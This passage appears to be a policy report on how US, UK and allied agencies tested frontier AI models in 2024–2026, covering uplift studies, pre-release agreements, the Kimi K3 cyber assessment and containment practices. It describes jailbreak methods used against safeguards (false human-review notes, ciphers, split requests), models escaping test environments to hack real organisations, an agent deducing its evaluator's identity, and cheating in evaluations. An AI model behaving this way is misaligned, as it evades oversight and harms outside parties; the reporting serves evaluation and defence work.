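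The opposite error is to miss an ability the model has, which can happen when the prompt is confusing, the model has too little time to reason, or it refuses to answer. In a test for dangerous abilities this is the worse mistake, because it makes the model look safer than it is. Evaluators therefore adjust the prompt and settings to try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. For example, CAISI got lower scores when it ran mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's prompt.

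During elicitation, a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the model does well on certain tasks will overstate how well it does on others. To prevent this, the International Network suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning the prompt on 70–80% of the full set, and keeping 20–30% aside for the final score. Scoring on fewer tasks makes the result less precise. With 25 of 100 tasks left for scoring, the standard error of a 60% score doubles from about five percentage points to almost ten. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of tasks could use a much smaller share for tuning.

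### Experiments with people

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a person can do. It can be harmful, as when a model helps a novice build a weapon, or welcome, as when it helps a programmer finish sooner. A benchmark can show that a model answers chemistry questions correctly, but not whether its answers would enable a beginner to make anything. On 24 November 2026, NIST published a draft on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February 2027.

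An uplift study is usually designed like a medical trial. The researchers recruit people with suitable skills and choose a task and a way to score it. They randomly assign each person to work either with the model or with whatever people would otherwise use, such as an internet search. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, and the difference between their average scores is the estimated uplift. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or enthusiasm from those who don't, and the researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of the model.

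Testing people costs much more than testing software, so these studies are often small. If five of 25 people succeed without a model and ten of 25 succeed with it, the observed success rate doubles, but the 20-percentage-point difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. A study this small could easily miss a real danger or report one that doesn't exist.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) starts from four standard questions about any experiment: whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, whether the model caused it, whether the score measures the skill of interest, and whether the result would hold for other people and settings. It adds a fifth principle, that others should be able to repeat and verify the work.

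It has become harder to recruit a comparison group that works without AI. METR, a non-profit AI evaluation group, found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025, and it began a larger study that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that many programmers then declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who declined were probably the ones AI helped most, so the new study was likely to understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

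METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which every participant had a model. Researchers randomly assigned people either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours of working time to make the same program for adapting an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids asking anyone to give up AI, but it measures the advantage of one model over another, and a security agency also needs to know what a person could do with no model at all. Because the pilot used a single task, the figure may not apply to other research.

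New models also appear faster than researchers can recruit participants and run a trial. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies. The remedies that emerged included standard task libraries and evaluation software with numbered versions. Both would save researchers from designing each study from scratch and make results easier to compare across studies.

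### Hidden data in a closed environment

NIST's most direct remedy for contamination is the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026 and run by its Information Technology Laboratory. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the program as volunteer testing in a closed environment on "blind data", meaning data that entrants have not seen. The closed environment adds protection because sending questions to a model on a company's own servers may reveal them to the company, and they could then end up in the next round of training.

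The first three tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. In all three, vision language models, which take pictures as well as text, analyze images. NIST plans to add other tasks. Researchers can volunteer models for testing. NIST released the evaluation plan in July and scheduled testing to begin in August, so it had no scores at the launch.

AITE is much better than a public benchmark for checking whether a model still handles images well when it could not have memorised the data. It is less useful for finding out which models are dangerous, because the first tasks do not test hacking or weapons knowledge, and a developer who expects an embarrassing result can choose not to take part. Hidden data also becomes a less reliable test if a developer can enter many versions of a model and see each score, because the developer can learn from the scores which changes suit the test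 without seeing any questions.

The test environment has to prevent capable models from escaping, as well as keep developers out. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* partly links the attention AITE has received to reports that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face.

### Tests built with outsiders

NIST does not own all the data, models and questions that a realistic test needs. A hospital may be unable to share patient records, a developer may refuse to share its model, and the questions may be classified. On 27 March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes free software for such situations, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates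 With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. Typically, the researcher submits a program, the data's owner approves it and runs it on the owner's machines, and the researcher receives only the result.

This could allow tests that secrecy now prevents, including NIST's example of productivity studies in real workplaces. It also makes mistakes harder for testers to notice. CAISI discovered cheating when it read transcripts, which a tester who receives only a score can't do. The agreement is for research into methods, so it is not yet known whether OpenMined's software can give evaluators enough detail without exposing the secrets.

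The chemistry benchmark DualChem came from an earlier agreement, which Scale AI and CAISI's predecessor announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject, and experts compiled 600 questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 models, and FedScoop reports that they were typically about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. The standard error on 600 questions is about two points, so the gap between the best model and a typical one is too large to be due to chance.

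The models were less impressive at judging risk than at chemistry. They often rated the seriousness of a question differently from the experts, and in most cases they answered even when they had recognised a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This suggests that teaching a model to recognise a dangerous question is not enough to make it refuse.

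Scale has kept the data private to prevent contamination. The company has a commercial interest in the government finding DualChem useful, because building tests is part of its business and its head of policy told FedScoop that it could easily produce more of them in other fields. The larger problem is that the scores measure the accuracy of models' answers, while Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice gets from a model. Measuring that uplift would require novices to attempt the work with and without a model.

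## Testing unreleased models under voluntary agreements

The most capable American models run on their developers' servers, so CAISI cannot download them as it could DeepSeek V4 Pro. Since 2024 it has obtained access to them before release through memoranda of understanding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these memoranda as not legally binding.

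### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024. Each memorandum provides for access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda also cover joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and CAISI planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. In its March 2026 briefing, NIST also listed a waiver of the companies' terms of service. Without this provision, testers who tried to jailbreak a model could be breaking the developer's rules.

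On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. Practice changed less, because CAISI had kept testing under the old agreements and had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

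The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website within a week. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that on 11 May the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's general site. Neither the department nor the White House explained why. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* described the deletion as a possible sign of disagreement inside the government, but noted that it did not necessarily mean the end of the programme. NIST had also published the announcement on its own website, so the deletion concealed little. However, the administration has not disclosed the agreements' detailed terms, and outsiders know them mainly from summaries such as the deleted announcement.

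### From access to retest

The developer first decides how much access to give testers. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access covers all the internals and lets testers retrain the model, which may bring out abilities that prompting misses.

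Testers also need information about the model and time to use it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and live scores from its filters. Neither company mentions giving access to the main model's internals, so by the standards of Charnock and colleagues, the testers seem to have had black-box access to the model, with unusually good information about its safeguards.

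CAISI's mandate largely determines which dangers it tests for, and the centre borrows experts through the TRAINS Taskforce, which was set up in November 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories joined, and the taskforce's subjects include nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They develop tests together, attack models in joint exercises and pass the findings to security agencies that can use them. Someone who defends government networks can judge better than a machine-learning specialist whether the hacking puzzles used to test a model resemble a real intrusion.

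The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there, while NIST said only that the agreements support such testing. The likely purpose is to let experts use secret information. For example, to check a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon, they may need to compare it with facts that they cannot enter on a company's ordinary servers. However, the developer's engineers may lack the clearance to read the results, which would make a fault harder to fix.

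Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Testers want these because if a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, for example, they can't tell whether it knows how. Safeguards can also fail after release, and testing a model without them shows how much harm it could then do.

Testers still need the protected version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Anthropic supplied a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence. The unprotected version also helped them score the results, because they could compare a jailbreak's output with the model's best answer. A jailbreak that gets past the filters but produces a vague or wrong answer is less dangerous than one that gets the model's best answer.

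The last steps are feedback, repair and retesting. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI switched off some defences so that UK AISI could test the others separately, and it suspended the system that bans abusive accounts. OpenAI notes that real attackers would not have this help, so some of the weaknesses UK AISI found would have been much harder for them to find.

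### The joint tests of late 2024

The fullest public accounts of pre-deployment testing are two joint reports from US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date, but the reports show how the testers worked. Each institute ran its own tests. For Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tried their tests on a small set of tasks and corrected the prompts and software before running the full set. They compared Claude with three models that were already public, to see what its release would add.

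NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyber, software development and safeguards. The o1 tests did not cover safeguards. The table gives some of the scores from both evaluations.

| Model | Tester | Tasks | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK AISI | Hacking, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
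| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | Improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK AISI | Software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK AISI | General reasoning | 47% | 35% |
| o1 | CAISI | 40 public hacking challenges, best of ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK AISI | Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | UK AISI | Hacking, "apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

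Several of these differences are too small to mean much. On CAISI's hacking challenges, Claude solved one task fewer than the best comparison model, and o1 solved four more. With only 40 tasks, a difference of four is less than one standard error if the scores are independent. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read o1's transcripts and commented on how realistic the tasks were and what the model did well or badly.

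The biology results depended heavily on the setup. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most kinds of multiple-choice research question. But when CAISI gave it software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, Claude beat the experts on questions about those sequences. A quicker test without the software would have missed this ability.

Publicly available jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of CAISI's tests, and UK AISI found that it could routinely get past them too. The institutes noted that other models had the same weakness.

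A model tested before release can differ from the version that people will use. The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied made mistakes in using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers adapted their agent programs to help it recover. It also lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version of o1.

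### The faults found in 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what the government testers had found. OpenAI's most serious example concerned ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and websites for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that seemed useless at first because other protections blocked them. When CAISI combined them with a hijacking attack, the combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

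This result was impressive, but it probably wasn't a success for testing before release. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its team understand how the system worked, but OpenAI describes the team attacking the released product, so the public was probably already using the agent when CAISI found the flaws.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards before the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The weaknesses included universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, and product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters. OpenAI changed its product settings, enforcement and filter training in response. According to the company, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. By then, attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques,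 and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before the attack was finished.

Anthropic asked both institutes to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect jailbreaks. Some of this testing took place before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found that a request could get past the filters entirely if it included a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of ciphers. Another attack, a universal jailbreak, disguised whole exchanges. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped only that version of the attack.

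NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the companies made security improvements because of CAISI's work, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the in-depth access that both companies gave. Both agencies refer readers to the companies for details. The companies chose which findings to describe, and neither said how many known weaknesses remained or how often the old attacks succeeded in the retests.

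### What the developer still controls

The agreements have worked better for fixing products than for judging whether to release them. Government testers with only the public version of a model would have faced usage limits and safeguards they could not switch off. Under the agreements, they could question the engineers, try unfinished defences and see some fixes within days. A law could entitle CAISI to a copy of each model, but forcing a company to hold weekly meetings or build special versions for testers would be harder. This is the best argument for voluntary testing, although companies could still offer more than a law required.

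OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, as part of a single national safety regime. The company has a commercial reason to prefer one set of rules to many, but its proposal also suggests that it has found the testing tolerable.

The developer still decides how long testers have. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues, while some outside evaluations last more than 20 working days. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to build new ones, fix mistakes and rerun tests. Longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule. It also gives more people a chance to leak secrets, and The Next Web reports that several federal officials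 worried about spies targeting any government access to unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of what each tester does.

Long collaboration can partly make up for short tests, because testers who already know a company's systems can find more complex faults. But an agency can lose that knowledge when testers leave. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had lost staff, that one director had been fired within days of being hired, and that the replacement had resigned a few months later.

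CAISI also cannot delay a release. In 2024 the institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the company released the model even though its safeguards had repeatedly failed. The decision was defensible because models of similar ability with similar weaknesses were already public. The institutes had not advised against the release, and they wrote in both joint reports that readers should not take the results as a sign that a model is safe or suitable to release. But the company would still have made the decision if the model had been much more dangerous.

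The public also learns little about the testing. CAISI published full reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but most of the later model evaluations that NIST lists for the centre are of Chinese models. This pattern began well before June 2026, when officials told the centre to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations may include tests after release, so the share of pre-deployment tests that it has published is unknown. The public cannot tell whether an unpublished evaluation found nothing serious or found a fault that the developer chose not to fix.

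## The joint UK and US assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi K2 Thinking, released a more capable model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its trained parameters by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of the model's cyber abilities. K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this area. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

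### Why two governments tested it

The agencies gave no reason for working together, but they had a standing arrangement to do so. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly, share access and research, and exchange staff, according to UK AISI. The pre-deployment tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed later that year.

CAISI and UK AISI probably saved time by working together. CAISI had already used ExploitBench, one of the two tests, on GLM-5.2, and UK AISI had experience with simulated networks like the one in the other test. The agencies published their findings a week after K3's release, whereas CAISI had taken a month with GLM-5.2. British involvement also makes it harder to dismiss the result as promotion of American models, although UK AISI relies on the companies that make those models for access.

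### The two cyber tests

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks use recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The benchmark records how far the model gets, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own instructions on the target (arbitrary code execution). K3 scored 32% but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any task, so the benchmark evidently gives credit for partial progress.

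The other test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave K3 initial access to the network and up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
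| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best models |

Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the assessment does not name the American models included in its averages. Readers therefore cannot tell how old those models were or how many months K3 lags behind them.

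The gap with the American models is too large to be due to chance. If ExploitBench scores were simple shares of tasks passed, that gap would be more than four standard errors, while K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 would be less than one. Partial credit and shared tasks probably make the true error smaller, and K3 was also ahead on the cyber range, so the ranking is probably right. The zero in the second row does not establish that the true success rate is zero, because a model that could achieve arbitrary code execution on 7% of such tasks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 41.

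K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, and that success matters more than its average result. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to pin down its success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The test network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the goal.

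### Safeguards and the limits of a preliminary test

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are active in the public versions, to measure the models' full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. The table therefore compares what the models can do. The difference in what an ordinary attacker could get from them may be smaller, because someone using the public version of an American model must first defeat or avoid its safeguards.

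But the finding about safeguards is narrow, because the assessment gives no refusal rate and does not break down K3's responses by type of harmful request. K3's refusals may be as uneven as GLM-5.2's were.

The agencies called the assessment preliminary because it used a small set of benchmarks. They attributed the selection to the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" but did not explain further. Perhaps they did not want to send private test questions to someone else's servers. K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' scores are based on more tasks in more areas of hacking. ExploitBench also gives the model the flaw to exploit, so it doesn't measure how well K3 finds new flaws.

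The assessment left out biology, chemistry and K3's resistance to hijacking. It also used a fixed token limit on the range. UK AISI had recently found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears, so K3 might have done better with a higher one. UK AISI said it planned a fuller test once the parameters were public, including shorter tasks at four levels of difficulty.

### What a warning can do

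TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot later published K3's parameters under a custom licence that lets other organisations run the model on their own equipment. Even if a licence prohibits attacks, the developer can't retrieve a copy from someone who ignores it. The agencies published their joint assessment while Moonshot could still have withheld the parameters, but neither agency had the power to make it do so, and they did not request it in the published findings.

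Testing is still useful to defenders after a model's parameters are public. From the K3 result, the owner of a small company network can learn that attackers can now run a model capable of completing a long intrusion without expert help at each step. The owner can respond by fixing known flaws sooner and monitoring for the activity that carried no penalty in the simulated network. Regular tests also give defenders some warning of new capabilities. In July, UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag holds, defenders have about half a year between an ability appearing in a closed model and anyone being able to download a model that has it.

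A developer can best reduce the danger before it publishes a model's parameters. In October Moonshot announced that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But the model kept a great deal of that ability. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published after the parameters came out, reported that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new and better-defended ranges. Outsiders cannot tell how much Moonshot's changes reduced the model's abilities without a test from before the changes.

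### A safe setting for dangerous tests

K3 later broke out of a cyber-testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). It was one of several models to do so in the summer of 2026. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that models had left test environments and hacked real organisations or websites, and that some of the companies' own researchers thought there could have been hundreds or thousands of escapes. UK AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

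In a cyber test, a model looks for weaknesses in computer systems, and the test environment is itself a computer system. In the key practices they issued in October, CAISI and the two security agencies therefore tell testers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their controls. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists the ten practices under five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

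NIST, NSA and CISA first recommend isolating the test by blocking network access except to approved destinations and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They advise testers to discard each machine after a single run, because an agent could otherwise leave something behind for the next one. They also recommend restricting communication between agents and looking for ways a model could copy its own parameters or keep running unobserved.

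The agent should have only the credentials it needs for its task. If a test requires access to one practice server, a password that also opens the laboratory's storage makes a minor fault serious. The instructions should also state the task's limits. This makes it easier to tell afterwards whether the agent broke a rule or the tester never set one, though it won't contain a model that ignores its instructions.

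Logging lets the testers notice an incident and reconstruct it. The practices treat monitoring and checking the monitors as separate jobs, since a monitor that has silently failed raises no alerts, just like one watching a well-behaved agent. They also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies had come close to doing this because of the volume of data, according to Johnson. People can't read every line from thousands of long runs, so the realistic arrangement is for software to raise alarms and for people to investigate them.

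The practices also call for a way to block or terminate an agent quickly, with some responses automated, because an agent can do a lot of damage before a person reads the alert. Johnson reports that, under the guidance, executives should be involved in decisions to pause or restart a project once they know the risks. Testers should confirm that the containment works and strengthen it before restarting.

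The incident plan covers what happens around the shutdown. Testers should decide in advance how to grade an incident's severity, rehearse their response, and give outsiders a way to report that an agent has reached them. The plan should also cover near-misses, where an incident was reasonably foreseeable but didn't happen. According to NSA (2026), possible incidents include contacting unauthorised systems, moving sensitive data and breaking into other machines. The guidance doesn't treat an outsider's hijacking of the agent as a control incident in itself, because the agent was following somebody's instructions.

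These precautions slow testing, and a total ban on internet access can hide some of a model's abilities. Isolation can also be less complete than it looks. In April UK AISI reported that an agent in its sandbox had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, despite initial countermeasures. On 1 October the institute announced security changes to its evaluations and acknowledged that more work remained.

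### Evaluators with and without legal powers

UK AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department. Like CAISI, it needs developers' consent to test unreleased models. It cannot stop a release. It works with OpenAI and Anthropic and has research agreements with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, Microsoft.

UK AISI differs from CAISI mainly in how much it publishes. In July 2026 it put out at least six pieces of work, including the K3 assessment and an admission that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has published results on American models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, while most of CAISI's recent public evaluations concern Chinese models. UK AISI also releases much of its testing software, including Inspect, which other evaluators can use to run and check their own tests. It works with many of the same companies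 as CAISI and still publishes, though it too must keep some findings confidential, so voluntary access alone does not explain CAISI's silence about American models.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that both institutes lack. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole Union. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

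The Act's duties for developers of new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but its timetable delayed these enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. The office therefore could not have used them when Moonshot released K3 in July. The Act also covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, so being based in China would not by itself exempt a developer now. But these powers are most useful before a developer releases a model's parameters, and using them then requires staff who can test the model quickly.

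Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2024, is closer to the British and American model. It produces guidance and does not license or fine developers. Its incident response framework starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable". Japan AISI considers conventional frameworks, including the NIST guide that the American practices build on, inadequate for systems whose reasons for acting are hidden and whose behaviour may be uncontrollable. It adds two criteria: whether operators can see what the system is doing and whether they can contain it. An operator who cannot tell how far an incident has spread may have to shut down every service, even those that were working properly.

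### What the International Network has agreed

Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its agreements concern testing methods, and members broadly agree on how to plan, run and report a benchmark. In 2025 members ran a joint exercise on testing agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. According to NIST, they have published a list of key practices and open questions, and they continued the work in Seoul in July 2026.

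Shared methods let one country use another's results without repeating every test, which matters when a new model is available for download within days. They do not give every member the same access, since the AI Office can demand a model that UK AISI has to request, and they do not oblige either body to publish its findings. Members would need a separate agreement on what result should delay a release, because two evaluators can measure the same success rate on a cyber range and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

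## The June 2026 executive order and classified review before release

Under Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, US security agencies measure how well AI models can hack computer systems and ask the developers of the most capable ones for early access. The government sets its own threshold for this one danger, and both the test and the threshold are classified. Participation is voluntary, but within four weeks of the signing the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited a launch at the government's request.

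### The terms of the order

Section 3 of the order, which the White House issued on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber capabilities. NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps to defend civilian ones. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The order gives no other definition, so outsiders cannot tell which models are covered.

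The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access if so, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will also get early access.

The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Many reports wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) describes companies sharing models "before they are released to the public", and Breaking Defense (2026) wrote of 30 days "prior to publication". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out the mistake. If a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. The banks might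 then use it for a week or a year before anyone else, because the order does not limit that stage or require a public release afterwards.

The stage with trusted partners is meant to give defenders a head start. If a bank can run a powerful hacking model on its own software before criminals get access to the model, it may find and repair the flaws in time. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) describes how Anthropic had already done something similar in April, when it withheld its Mythos model from the public and gave it to a small coalition of companies that included Amazon and Google. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and repairs are distributed. CISA is to help smaller organisations, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to covered models where appropriate.

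No test result stops a release under the order. The final clause of Section 3 states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits what officials can do under Section 3 but doesn't affect their powers under other laws. Under a standard closing provision, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under it if NSA misjudged a model.

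The order gives NIST a small role. The Treasury and the security agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the benchmark and the framework. But the NSA director does not have to consult NIST about the determination itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body like NIST significant, partly because the public can usually comment when federal agencies set standards but will have no chance to comment on these criteria. CAISI was already testing unreleased models under its own agreements with developers. Some officials thought the order gave CAISI's work to a new group, according to Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal report.

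### From a 90-day draft to an unpublished framework

Mythos's ability to find and exploit security flaws prompted the order. Some officials wanted an approval process like the one for new drugs, but the draft that leaked in May was much milder. It already contained the clause saying that the order did not create a licensing requirement, and it differed from the final text mainly in its 90-day review window.

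*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how President Trump nearly signed that draft. The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a ceremony on 21 May but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning to pass on an industry worry that voluntary review could become a licensing regime and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked for mandatory testing of advanced models. Trump signed the order on 2 June with the window cut to 30 days, which press reports described as critical for reassuring the industry.

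Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

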